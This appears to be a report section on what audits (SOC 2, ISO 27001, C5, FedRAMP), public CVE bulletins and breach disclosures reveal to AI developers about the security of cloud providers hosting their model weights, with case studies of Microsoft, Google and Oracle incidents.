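The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants designed SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) for companies that handle other companies' data. A Type I report covers whether a provider's security controls were suitably designed on a given date. Careful customers ask for a Type II report, which also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three to twelve months.

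The provider chooses which services and sites the report covers, and it writes the system description that the auditor works from. A neocloud with six sites could get a clean report on only the oldest four. The provider also chooses which of five categories to include (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), though security is compulsory. A developer should first check whether the report covers the building and the type of server it is renting. New AI clusters are likely to be missing, because a site that opened last month has no operating history for the auditor to test.

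Each provider also writes its own controls to meet the institute's broad criteria, such as having procedures to detect newly discovered flaws. One provider might commit to installing critical fixes within seven days, while another commits to reviewing its patch status every month and setting priorities by risk. The auditor has to judge whether each control is adequate, but no criterion sets a deadline for fixes. Both providers could therefore pass, even if the second left a serious flaw open for 60 days.

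The auditor then tests the controls. For an automated control, one test may be enough, on the theory that software does the same thing every time. For a control that people carry out hundreds of times a year, the auditor usually takes a sample, often of about 25 cases. Suppose a provider requires its engineers to install critical firmware fixes within 14 days, and they miss the deadline in 2 percent of cases. The chance that a random sample of 25 contains no late repair is:

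0.98^25 ≈ 0.60

If engineers missed the deadline for 2 percent of repairs and an auditor checked a sample of 25, the auditor would find no late repairs about 60 percent of the time. At that rate, a provider that made 50,000 repairs during the year would have made about 1,000 of them late. The auditor would need to check 149 repairs to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one late one. If engineers missed the deadline in 10 percent of cases, a sample of 25 would still contain no late repairs about 7 percent of the time. Samples of this size are good for detecting a control that nobody follows but poor for detecting occasional failures, even though a single failure may be enough for a thief.

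A larger sample does not help if the auditor draws it from an incomplete list. Auditors often sample repair tickets, and a server that is missing from the provider's inventory has no ticket. Auditors can also miss failures by visiting only some of a provider's sites. If all the failures are at one of 30 sites, an auditor who visits three at random has a 90 percent chance of missing them.

When a test finds a failure, the auditor lists it as an exception, for example that engineers repaired 2 of 25 sampled servers late. The provider can add an explanation, which the auditor does not normally test. The auditor can still give a clean overall opinion if other controls made up for the exceptions. The list of exceptions is therefore usually more informative than the opinion at the front of the report, although it rarely identifies the machines involved.

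The provider must also describe incidents that resulted from failed controls, or that caused it to seriously miss its commitments to customers. Like breach notices under cloud contracts, these descriptions can leave out a flaw that the provider fixed without finding any misuse.

A SOC 2 report can cover the controls of a provider's subcontractors or carve them out. If it carves them out, the auditor does not test the subcontractors, and the report only lists the controls that the provider assumes they have. If Oracle carved out Crusoe, for instance, OpenAI would need a second report to learn anything about the staff who handle the servers, and perhaps a third if another company guards the building. SOC 2 reports also list controls that the provider expects its customers to operate, so a developer that skips this list may be relying on a protection that nobody has turned on.

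Much of the evidence in an audit report is old by the time a customer reads it. If a report covers January to December 2025, a developer that reads it at the start of November 2026 sees evidence that is 10 to 22 months old. It has no evidence about servers that the provider installed in spring 2026. Providers often address the time since the audit period with a bridge letter, an unaudited statement from management that it knows of no important changes since then.

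### ISO 27001, C5 and the Cloud Security Alliance

ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited firm checks that the provider assesses its risks, chooses controls to deal with them and reviews the results. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. It is short and gives the scope but no test results. A longer document, the statement of applicability, lists which of the standard's 93 suggested controls the provider uses and why it left out the rest. A developer should ask for this statement, since the certificate alone contains almost nothing about patching.

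Germany's Federal Office for Information Security publishes the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5). Auditors test and report much as they do for SOC 2, but the office writes more of the detail itself, which makes it easier for customers to compare providers. The 2020 edition calls for providers to run automated checks for known flaws at least monthly and to maintain an online register of known flaws, updated daily. Such a register comes close to what a developer needs, but it lists the flaws rather than the machines that still have them.

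The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, runs a public registry called STAR. At its first level, providers fill in a long questionnaire about their own security. At the second, an outside auditor examines them, usually alongside a SOC 2 or ISO 27001 audit. Developers can read the questionnaires for free and use them to compare providers before talking to any of them, but most answers are a yes or no with a short explanation.

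| Scheme | Patching | Configuration | Staff access | Incidents | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the provider kept to its own rules, in a sample | Tests of selected settings and of approvals for changes | Samples of permissions and access reviews; no headcount | Serious ones linked to failed controls | Customers, in confidence |
| ISO 27001 | That a process exists | That a process exists | That a process exists | That a process exists | Anyone, for the certificate; the rest by request |
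| C5 | As SOC 2, against more specific criteria | As SOC 2, plus where data is stored | As SOC 2 | How the provider handles them and informs customers | Customers, usually in confidence |
| STAR questionnaire | Provider's own answers | Provider's own answers | Provider's own answers | Provider's own answers | Anyone |

The Cloud Security Alliance also publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI systems. Version 1.1, from June 2026, comes with separate instructions for auditing cloud providers and for auditing the companies that make models. *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Cloud Service Providers (CSP)* (2026) tells auditors to check how a provider informs customers about flaws in shared services, how long it takes to patch them, and whether users can see the risks that earlier audits identified. A developer would ask nearly the same questions, but the guidelines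 are written for auditors and give customers no right to the answers.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) calls for a developer's auditors to obtain SOC 2 or ISO 27001 reports and confirm that the audits covered the places where the developer trains and deploys its models. Anthropic and OpenAI train and deploy their models mostly on rented machines. Unless the cloud provider gives the developer's auditor access, that auditor has to rely on the provider's own report, so a small sample or a carve-out in the provider's audit also weakens the developer's audit.

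### What FedRAMP demands after the certificate

The US government asks for much more recent evidence. In 2011 it set up the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies could share one security assessment of a cloud service instead of each doing their own. A certified provider has to keep sending information for as long as it holds the certificate.

FedRAMP currently runs two versions of the scheme. The older one, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the NIST control catalogue and relies mainly on documented plans. Under Rev5, providers scan their systems every month and maintain a "plan of action and milestones", which lists each unrepaired flaw with the affected equipment, discovery date and planned repair date. The newer version, 20x, relies mainly on measured results, much of it in formats that software can read. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026)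 announced that 20x was no longer a pilot. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on June 11, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), and Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change* (2026) expects existing ones to end by the end of 2028.

Certificates come in four classes, from A, which gives the least assurance, to D. Few providers have reached the higher classes through 20x. Will (2026) reports in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that in November 2026 Perplexity, an AI search company, became the first provider to get a full Class C certificate through 20x. In October 2026, FedRAMP (2026) was still publishing proposed requirements for a Class D pilot, so hosts still get Class D certificates through Rev5.

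New rules on security flaws apply to both versions from December 7, 2026. FedRAMP had planned to make them mandatory in June 2027 but moved the date up after CISA issued a directive on faster patching. FedRAMP (2026) said the monthly scans that most Rev5 providers use are insufficient. Providers that miss the December date can keep their certificates until March 7, 2027, under a corrective action plan. After that, FedRAMP will revoke them.

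CISA's directive requires agencies to patch a flaw within three days if it meets at least three of four conditions, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026). The conditions are that the software is connected to the internet, the flaw is on CISA's list of flaws attackers have used, attackers can automate the attack, and the attack gives them partial or total control. At one agency, only 1 percent of flaws had to be patched within three days, and more than 60 percent could wait for the next regular update.

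These conditions make sense for a government office but suit a rented AI cluster less well. For example, a flaw in a management controller that has no internet connection could let an attacker take over a server. If the flaw also has no CVE number, it cannot be on CISA's list, so it can meet at most two of the four conditions. The three-day deadline then never applies, even though the flaw could expose a model's weights.

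This flaw would be more urgent under FedRAMP's own timetable. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to rate each flaw from N0 to N5 by the harm it could do to agencies. They also judge whether attackers can probably exploit it and whether an attack could reach it from the internet. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) then sets how long providers have to reduce the danger. In a 20x Class B service, they should take no more than four days for a flaw with the top rating if attackers can probably exploit it over the internet. The limit is eight days if the internet can't reach the flaw, and 32 days if the provider thinks nobody is likely to exploit it.

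The provider makes these judgments itself, and the timetable is only a recommendation. FedRAMP warns that providers who recklessly dismiss flaws will put their certification at risk, but it can probably enforce that warning best after something has gone wrong.

### What the monthly report leaves out

FedRAMP reporting is much more current than any SOC 2 report. At least once a month, the provider must report what it has done about every flaw since its previous report. For each open flaw, the provider gives the time of discovery, the danger rating, the expected date of the next improvement, and whether the repair is overdue. FedRAMP also recommends machine-readable data, updated every two weeks for Class C services and every week for Class D.

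The old Rev5 list has a column for the affected equipment, but the new report does not have to identify it, which is an important loss for developers. The required fields include the provider's internal tracking number, but no CVE number, component or list of machines. Providers may also group flaws that affect similar equipment. Fifty unrepaired servers could therefore appear as one line with a tracking number that outsiders cannot interpret, and a developer could not tell whether its own servers were among them.

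FedRAMP also lets providers scan only a sample of effectively identical machines, unless sampling would make detection less effective. But a server that missed an update is no longer identical to the others, and the provider may not know that until it scans the server. A separate rule reduces this risk by requiring 20x Class B providers to verify the status of their machines every seven days.

If a provider has not dealt with a flaw within 192 days of evaluating it, or does not expect to, it must label the flaw "accepted". It must then explain why, but no longer has to estimate when things will improve. A list of accepted flaws would be valuable to a developer because it shows which weaknesses the provider has decided to tolerate.

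For configuration and access, 20x uses the 46 indicators in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026). Under these, providers should grant staff access only when they need it, keep logs that are hard to tamper with, check machines for unplanned changes, and use cryptography to verify that nobody has altered them. One indicator calls for automatic, real-time inventories of all equipment and software. A host that meets it would have trouble arguing that it cannot produce a daily list of the servers that hold a developer's weights. None of the indicators deals specifically with entry to buildings or access to racks, so they would do little to settle Habryka and Karnofsky's argument about technicians.

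FedRAMP wants assessors to explain in their summaries where a control failed, lacked evidence or remained in dispute. Assessors must also check that the provider has not changed a summary's meaning when passing it on.

Incident reports have become faster for the worst cases but cover less. Providers previously had one hour to report any suspected or confirmed incident, according to Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment On Overhaul To Incident Communications Procedures* (2026). The replacement FedRAMP proposed in April would give a Class D provider 15 minutes to report the most damaging incidents, and a Class B provider between six hours and one business day. The clock would start only after the provider finished evaluating the incident. Davis Wright Tremaine confirms that the final rules include deadlines as short as 15 minutes.

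Providers now have to report an incident to FedRAMP only if it affects, or probably will affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data, which FedRAMP (2026) defines as data that agencies and their users supply. If a thief took Claude's weights from a commercial server and touched no federal customer data, the host would not have to report the theft. Every three months, providers must summarize their reportable incidents or attest that there were none, and the host could truthfully attest to none despite the theft.

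### Whether an AI developer can see the data

Providers must share their FedRAMP data with FedRAMP and with the agencies that use the service. A private developer has no right to the data, but a provider may share it because it usually remains the provider's property, according to FedRAMP's *Certification Data Sharing* (2026).

Sharing the data with a developer might also take little more than creating an account, because providers already have to put it in an online "trust center", where approved readers can get it without asking each time. The usual worry about helping attackers hardly applies, since FedRAMP tells providers to leave out details that would probably help an attacker and to expect that someone may leak the data.

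Developers that sell to the government have the best case for access to their cloud providers' data. FedRAMP's definitions recommend, but do not require, that providers share data with other cloud companies in most cases. OpenAI could reasonably claim to be a cloud company when it offers ChatGPT to agencies from another company's data centers. FedRAMP added ChatGPT to its list of priority AI services in September 2025.

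Developers are less likely to get into the quarterly meetings where providers answer agencies' questions. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) discourages providers from inviting outsiders who have no specific reason to attend, because agencies speak less freely in front of them. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a draft from May, also limits what agencies can ask for, prohibiting them from adding their own security requirements unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need.

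Even a developer with full access to the reports would be reading about other customers' risks. The certificate covers a particular service, which a provider may run in separate government regions, and the danger ratings measure harm to government agencies. A flaw that exposed a cluster used only by Anthropic might be rated N0 or fall outside the scheme.

Some of the information is public, however. Providers must publish a list of the services their certificate covers, detailed enough for a customer to see which services are not covered. FedRAMP's online marketplace shows each service's certification history, and since November it has also listed the third-party products the service depends on and whether they are certified. It also marks services under a corrective action plan, so between December 2026 and March 2027 a developer can look up which of its hosts' certified services have needed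 one and ask whether the new rules on flaws were the reason.

### Trouble at certified providers

Breaches at certified providers are weak evidence against the certificates. Nearly every large cloud company holds several, so almost any large cloud breach will happen at a certified company. A fair test would compare similar providers with and without certificates, but all the hyperscalers have them. These breaches are more useful for showing what kinds of problems auditors tend to miss.

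Microsoft had a full set of certificates when intruders read US officials' email in 2023. The government board that reviewed the intrusion recommended that FedRAMP reassess older certifications periodically and hold special reviews after very serious incidents.

A 2023 breach at Okta, which manages logins for other companies, shows how much a certification's value depends on its scope. An intruder got into Okta's customer support system and took the names and email addresses of everyone who used it. Customers in Okta's most secure FedRAMP environment were unaffected because they used a separate support system. That counts in FedRAMP's favor, but it did not protect customers on the ordinary service. An AI developer on a host's commercial cloud could be in the same position.

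FedRAMP has itself found some basic failures at providers it certified. In September 2025, CISA issued an emergency directive about attacks on Cisco security equipment. FedRAMP (2026) wrote that its urgent emails about the directive "systematically failed to reach" certified providers because of badly maintained inboxes and ticketing systems. These providers had passed assessments of their incident procedures. FedRAMP now requires providers to receive and answer its messages, and it tests their inboxes every quarter.

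An annual audit is also a poor way to notice a sudden backlog of security fixes. *Renee Dudley's Techdirt Profile* (Dudley, 2026), which reprints a ProPublica investigation, describes a May 2026 Microsoft meeting about flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. In April alone, Mythos had found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. A manager said the model was finding bugs faster than Microsoft could fix them. Microsoft was fixing its own product rather than patching rented servers, and the story does not involve a breach. But a backlog like this can build up within weeks, and a customer relying on a SOC 2 report might not read about it until a year later, if at all.

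FedRAMP's monthly reports should reveal such a backlog much sooner. Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers*, a blog post from a security assessment firm, describes some critics' worry that providers will rush to meet the automation and reporting requirements without much improving their security. The critics may be right about some providers, since reporting a flaw is easier than taking a server offline to fix it. The reports would still help a developer, because they would at least show that repairs were falling behind.

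## Public disclosure of cloud flaws and breaches

A developer that can't see a cloud provider's audit data can still read its public disclosures. The large providers publish security bulletins, request CVE numbers for some of their flaws, and occasionally describe a break-in. Reading this material requires no contract or confidentiality agreement. But the provider decides most of what goes into these disclosures, and usually publishes them only after fixing the problem.

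### How a provider-side flaw becomes public

A flaw can be disclosed only after someone finds it. The provider's engineers find many, and outside researchers find others, often for a reward. The Atlantic Council brief reports that Google's program for cloud flaws paid out about $3.6 million over a year. Nanos and colleagues know of only one neocloud, Together, that pays researchers, while the rest offer at most a contact address. Attackers find flaws too, and the provider may discover those only when it notices the attack.

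Cloud providers repair flaws on their own servers, and for years most kept quiet about these repairs. In June 2022 Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security firm Tenable, accused Microsoft of silently patching one of two flaws that Tenable had found in Azure Synapse, a data analysis service. According to his complaint, quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft*, anyone using the service could have exploited either flaw.

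After repairing a flaw, the provider chooses whether to issue a CVE number. Microsoft, Google and Amazon can all assign CVE numbers to flaws in their own products. Under the CVE program's rules, a provider "should" assign one if the flaw could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the provider needs to act on it or assess the risk, but it doesn't have to. An outside researcher who plans to publish puts some pressure on the provider to disclose the flaw, but that pressure is absent when the provider's own staff find it.

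An undisclosed flaw also stays off CISA's list of exploited flaws. To list a flaw, CISA requires a CVE number, reliable evidence of an attack, and a clear action that defenders can take. Even with a CVE number, a repaired cloud flaw fits the last condition badly because customers have nothing to install.

A recent case at Microsoft shows how an attack can stay off the list. On July 23, 2026, Microsoft introduced a flaw into Entra Connect Health, which monitors customers' login systems. It noticed the flaw on November 9 and fixed it on November 19, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers exploited Microsoft Entra Connect Health flaw to access tenant data* (2026). Meanwhile, intruders read the email addresses of customers' technical contacts and some account details. They got no passwords or keys, but they could use the information to write convincing phishing emails.

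Microsoft told the affected customers directly and gave them all three dates, which is more than its standard contract specifically promises. The service was exposed for 119 days, and Microsoft noticed the flaw after 109. However, an administrator who received the notice wrote that there was no public advisory or CVE number yet. A customer whose data the intruders had not read would have had no official way to learn of the exposure.

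### What the three largest providers publish

Microsoft changed its policy in June 2024, promising in *Toward greater transparency* (2024) to assign CVE numbers to critical cloud flaws even when customers don't need to take any action. Google made the same promise later that year, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities*. Both companies tag these entries as flaws in services that only the provider runs, so customers can search for them or filter them out.

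Both promises cover only critical flaws, and the provider decides which flaws are critical. The Atlantic Council objects that severity scores involve judgment, so leaving them to the provider distorts the public data. The objection is sound, but the promises have produced a lot of disclosure. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Patches Exploited Entra ID Vulnerability* (2026) reports that Microsoft announced 22 fixes on one Thursday in August 2026, most of which it had already made on its own servers. Six of the flaws had the maximum severity score of 10.

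The worst-sounding of them was in Entra ID, the service that checks logins for most Microsoft products. An attacker could have used it to run code over the internet without logging in. A Microsoft employee found the flaw, and Microsoft published it even though no outsider was about to reveal it. But Microsoft first marked the flaw as exploited, and SecurityWeek reported it that way. The next day, Microsoft (2026) corrected the entry to "No" and called this "an informational change only." Microsoft did not explain the mistake in the advisory, or say when the flaw appeared and when it was fixed. Developers that use Entra ID had to rely on that entry, which was wrong at first, to decide whether to replace their credentials.

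Other entries contain even less. CIRCL's *Azure Entra ID Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) reproduces the public record of another critical flaw in the same service, with a summary that repeats the title word for word.

Google's bulletins are more useful because many of them include the repair date. Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins* from June 29 to October 28, 2026 include eight flaws that Google fixed on its own servers on a stated date. The table shows how long after each repair Google disclosed the flaw.

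| Service | What an attacker could do | Severity | Repaired | Published | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application Integration | Run code | Critical | September 11 | October 28 | 47 |
| Application Integration | Impersonate a program's account | High | August 27 | October 14 | 48 |
| Compute Engine | Copy disk data without permission | High | August 31 | October 26 | 56 |
| Application Integration | Read Google's internal files | High | June 30 | September 28 | 90 |
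| Application Integration | Run code on shared production servers | Critical | June 28 | September 28 | 92 |
| Application Integration | Send commands inside Google's production network | Critical | June 17 | September 28 | 103 |
| BigQuery Data Transfer Service | Run code and gain extra privileges | Critical | May 1 | August 26 | 117 |
| Integration Connectors | Take over a customer's project | High | December 11, 2025 | September 4 | 267 |

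The median delay was 91 days. All eight flaws have CVE numbers, including the four that Google rated high rather than critical, which is more than Google promised. However, one bulletin from September describes a critical flaw without listing a CVE number.

The flaw in Compute Engine, Google's service for renting virtual machines, matters most to AI developers because it let users copy data from a disk without the required permissions, and developers may keep model weights on such disks. Google published the flaw 56 days after fixing it. A developer that keeps detailed access logs for 30 days would have deleted the last relevant entry almost four weeks before publication. Google did not state in any of the eight bulletins when the flaw first appeared, how far back it had checked for misuse, or what it had found.

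Google can reasonably wait a few weeks before publishing a notice, since it may need to confirm the repair and look for similar mistakes elsewhere. But it could warn the affected customers privately before then.

Google has less control over when it discloses a flaw in software that other companies also use. In July 2026, while still installing the fix, it published a bulletin on Januscape, a flaw in Linux's virtualization software that let an attacker break out of a virtual machine and take over the server. The flaw potentially exposed every virtual machine on a large class of Intel servers, though Google reported no evidence of attacks on its customers. A customer could learn that repairs were under way, but not whether its own servers had been fixed.

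In August, after repairing its servers, Google announced a second flaw of this kind and listed its severity as "None". A customer that sorts bulletins by severity could easily miss it.

Amazon has a narrower policy. According to its vulnerability reporting page, it assigns CVE numbers mainly to flaws that customers have to fix or assess themselves, or that are likely to become public anyway. A serious flaw that Amazon's engineers find and fix on Amazon's servers may therefore never get one. The two Amazon entries from April 2026 in *Cloud vulnerabilities*, a list kept by the security company Intruder, fit this policy. One concerns Firecracker, Amazon's open-source virtualization software, and the other a research tool, and customers can install updates for both. These two entries can't show how many flaws Amazon repairs without assigning CVE numbers.

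These differences make it hard to compare cloud providers by counting their flaws. STAR Labs' *Azure*, an unofficial tally, lists 512 CVE entries for Microsoft's cloud up to June 2026, with 98 rated critical and none marked as exploited. The total includes flaws in software that customers run themselves. A count limited to Microsoft's own servers would still omit flaws that Microsoft rated below critical and did not publish. A lower count for Amazon might mean that it had fewer flaws or that it published fewer of them.

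### Fixes that arrive before the announcement

Google's software gVisor shows that a long delay in disclosing a flaw can have both good and bad effects. gVisor isolates programs that the operator doesn't trust, such as code written by an AI model, so that they can't reach the rest of the server. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared the release date of each gVisor fix with the date of its CVE entry. Across seven flaws, the fix was released a median of 165 days before the CVE entry appeared.

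The median somewhat understates the usual gap. Three of the seven flaws date from around 2018, before the earliest release the researchers could check, and the researchers consider these three unrepresentative. The fixes for the other four came 165, 370, 445 and 458 days before the CVE entries, a median of about 408 days. Four flaws are a very small sample, but every gap was more than five months.

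gVisor was repaired months before the flaw became public, so anyone who always ran the newest version was protected by then. Users of older versions had no CVE entry to prompt them to update, even though a skilled attacker could find the weakness by comparing the repaired code, which was public, with the old code. Customers of a cloud provider that builds on gVisor usually can't tell whether it was running a repaired version.

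Providers still have to install a fix after it is published, so publishing it together with the flaw does not solve this problem. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that Firecracker's maintainers normally published both on the same day. But e2b, a company that builds sandboxes for AI agents on Firecracker, had not changed the default Firecracker version in its self-hosted product for 399 days. That version lacked the fix for the April 2026 Firecracker flaw at least 44 days after the fix was released. The researchers could not see which version e2b used in its own cloud service, so they rated that service "opaque".

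They also refused to give libkrun, another isolation program, a good mark for having no published CVE entries. The program might have no flaws, nobody might have looked hard for them, or its maintainers might have fixed them without announcing it. A developer should be equally careful with a neocloud that has a clean public record, especially if it pays nobody to look for flaws.

### The volunteer database

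Flaws without CVE numbers can still become public through researchers' blogs, conference talks and the providers' own notices. The Open Cloud Vulnerability and Security Issue Database collects these reports. The security firm Wiz supports it, and contributors can add or correct entries. Each entry has space for the provider, the affected service, the period when attackers could have exploited the flaw, known attacks, and ways for customers to check whether they were affected. This format meets a developer's needs better than a CVE record, where the only dates are often those of publication and revision.

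The database can only include what someone has already made public. The Atlantic Council points out that the database's organizers can't require providers to take part, so it can't give a full account of the flaws in any cloud. Coverage also depends on what researchers choose to study, and they have more reason to study Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which have millions of customers between them, than a neocloud that rents most of its chips to a few AI companies. Wiz is also now part of Google, so a cloud provider's parent company supports a public record of its competitors' mistakes, though this doesn't make the entries wrong.

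The Atlantic Council mentions a second volunteer project, the Cloud Security Notification Framework, which offers providers a common format for alerts. If providers adopted it, a developer with six cloud providers could use the same software to read all their alerts, though the providers would still choose which alerts to send.

### More flaws on record in 2026

The number of published flaws has risen sharply since AI models became good at finding them. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* counts 4,275 new CVE entries in January 2026 and 17,223 in November. The total for the first 11 months of 2026 was 106,057, compared with 47,801 for all of 2025. Entries rated critical rose from 255 in November 2025 to 1,439 in November 2026.

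Epoch AI notes that a large jump in CVE counts coincided with the April announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview. By late May, Anthropic said the model had helped find more than 10,000 serious bugs, not all of them public. But CVE counts also change when organizations change their reporting habits. For example, Linux's maintainers began numbering thousands of routine bug fixes in 2024, which raised the total without making Linux less secure.

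In August 2026 Nanos and colleagues published quarterly counts for software that AI clusters depend on. They had expected to find a similar rise, but the counts for Nvidia's chip driver, its CUDA programming software, PyTorch, Kubernetes and Docker had not risen significantly. The results for Linux were mixed.

The two findings are compatible because Epoch AI counts flaws in all kinds of software, while Nanos and colleagues looked at five widely used programs. Their article also appeared on August 30, before the recent rise in published flaws. Between September and November, organizations published 49,146 CVE entries, more than in all of 2025, and some of these may concern the same five programs.

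Nanos and colleagues did find surges in CVE entries for Nvidia's and AMD's wider collections of AI software, and in entries from members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Mythos. They doubt that AI explains all of this. AI software is changing quickly and has many more users, Glasswing members may like to advertise their bug fixes, and the researchers ran many other tests that found no increase. They suggest, among other things, that human reviewers now have so many reports to check that publication lags far behind discovery. In that case, the number of known but unpublished flaws could be growing even where the count of published entries is flat.

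The increase makes public lists harder for AI developers to use just as the lists become more important. The National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity ratings and other details to CVE entries, already had a growing backlog in early 2025, after submissions rose 32 percent in a year. A developer with good software can still sort through thousands of entries for the programs it runs itself, but it relies on its cloud providers to disclose flaws in their internal systems.

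Google's cloud bulletins have not increased nearly as much as CVE entries. Google Cloud reached bulletin number 74 of 2026 on October 28, and number 76 of 2025 on December 8, 2025. This is a crude comparison, since one bulletin can cover many flaws. The published record doesn't show whether the increase is smaller because AI has found few new weaknesses in Google's cloud, because Google groups several in one bulletin, or because Google has fixed many without issuing a bulletin.

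### The Microsoft email intrusion of 2023

The most detailed public account of a failure at a cloud provider comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and outside experts. Its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how a hacking group linked to China, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, read email from 22 organizations and more than 500 people. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone and had access to some accounts for at least six weeks.

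The intruders had a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. When someone logs in, Microsoft issues a token, a small file that proves who the person is, and signs it with a key like this. A thief with the key can make valid-looking tokens without any passwords. Microsoft should have retired this key years earlier, but it had stopped replacing keys of this type in 2021 after a manual replacement caused a major outage. The key was supposed to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let the intruders use it for business and government email too.

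The State Department, a Microsoft customer, noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. On June 15, 2023, its security team received an alert from a rule it had written to detect unusual access to mailboxes, and the department told Microsoft the next day. The rule relied on a log of which programs had opened which emails, and Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a more expensive license.

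Microsoft then gave the public an inaccurate explanation. On September 6, 2023, it wrote that the key had probably ended up in a crash dump, a snapshot of a failed system's memory, and that the intruders had taken it from there using an engineer's compromised account. Microsoft later found no crash dump that contained the key. It told the Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 12, 2024, after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its report, Microsoft still did not know how the intruders had obtained the key.

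The wrong explanation could have led customers to make bad decisions. If the thieves had taken the key from a crash dump, Microsoft could fix the problem by keeping keys out of crash dumps, but if nobody knows how they got it, the same method might work again. A developer that keeps weights at Microsoft would want to know which was true, and from September to March it had only Microsoft's post to rely on.

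The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It found that other large cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked, such as replacing keys automatically. It recommended that cloud providers include essential security logs at no extra charge, tell customers and the government more about incidents, and disclose all their known flaws, even those that customers can't fix.

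Microsoft did some of this. It began giving the more detailed logs to customers on standard licenses, and it introduced its CVE policy in June 2024, about two months after the report. But the policy promises CVE numbers only for critical flaws, which is much less than disclosing all flaws. The Atlantic Council judged in 2026 that no provider fully follows the Board's recommendation.

Flaws of similar reach have continued to appear. In July 2025 the researcher Dirk-jan Mollema reported one in Entra ID that could have given an attacker control of almost any customer's account. Microsoft fixed it within three days, according to Maruccia's *Microsoft patches critical Entra ID flaws that endangered millions of tenants*. The fix was quick, but Microsoft learned of the flaw because an honest outsider looked for it and reported it.

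The Board had no power to demand documents or testimony, so it could reach its findings only because Microsoft cooperated. The US Department of Homeland Security dissolved the Board in early 2025. When customers began asking Oracle about a suspected breach two months later, no such public body existed to investigate.

### Oracle in 2025

On March 20, 2025, a hacker offered to sell about six million records, supposedly from the servers that handle logins for Oracle Cloud. Oracle replied, "There has been no breach of Oracle Cloud," and added that no Oracle Cloud customer had lost any data. The Atlantic Council dates this disputed incident to May 2025, but the news article it cites appeared on March 31.

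But evidence soon suggested that a breach had occurred. The hacker had placed a text file on a login server with an Oracle Cloud web address, and the Internet Archive had saved a copy. The news site BleepingComputer sent samples of the stolen data to several companies named in it, and they confirmed that the details were genuine. Security researchers suspected that the hacker had used a 2021 flaw in Oracle's login software. Oracle had released a patch for that flaw long before, so if the researchers were right, it had not installed the patch on its own server.

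In early April, Bloomberg reported that Oracle was privately telling some customers about a theft of login details. Oracle said the system involved had been out of use for eight years. But one of Bloomberg's sources said that some of the stolen logins were from 2024.

Oracle then wrote to customers that Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, its current cloud service, had not been breached. It said a hacker had taken user names from "two obsolete servers" that were never part of that service, and that the passwords on them were unusable. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont argued that Oracle was relying on a distinction between product names, because it had renamed its older cloud service Oracle Classic. By his account, Oracle's first denial was true only if "Oracle Cloud" excluded the older service.

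On April 16, CISA advised organizations to reset passwords that might be affected, though it described the scope of the incident as unconfirmed. By then, customers had waited almost four weeks for official advice.

Oracle handled a second incident in much the same way. Sometime after January 22, 2025, an intruder used stolen customer credentials to reach old servers at Oracle Health, Oracle's medical records business. Oracle noticed on February 20. According to BleepingComputer, Oracle told the affected hospitals in letters that didn't carry its letterhead and left them to work out whether they had to inform patients.

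Neither incident is known to have affected an AI developer's systems. They matter here because OpenAI has committed $300 billion to Oracle, and Oracle's statements depended heavily on what it counted as part of its cloud. A developer that asks whether a host has had a breach should therefore name the systems it means, including old login servers and equipment that subcontractors run.

### What the law makes a provider report

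US securities rules, the US incident-reporting law CIRCIA, and Europe's NIS2 directive could each require a cloud provider to report a breach. They were written for different audiences, and none was written primarily for customers.

| Rule | Position in 2026 | Who receives the report | Deadline | What customers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US securities rules | Adopted in 2023 | The public | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | A short description, if the incident matters to investors |
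| CIRCIA | Law since 2022, but its duties depend on a final rule, which CISA had delayed to May 2026 | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Nothing directly |
| NIS2 | In effect, through each EU country's own law | National authorities | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller report | Sometimes a notice, if the incident is likely to disrupt their service |

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to disclose a cyber incident that a reasonable investor would consider important. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company, but can leave out technical details that would hinder its response. Microsoft filed such a disclosure in January 2024, a week after discovering that Russian hackers had read its executives' email, although it said the incident had not materially affected its operations.

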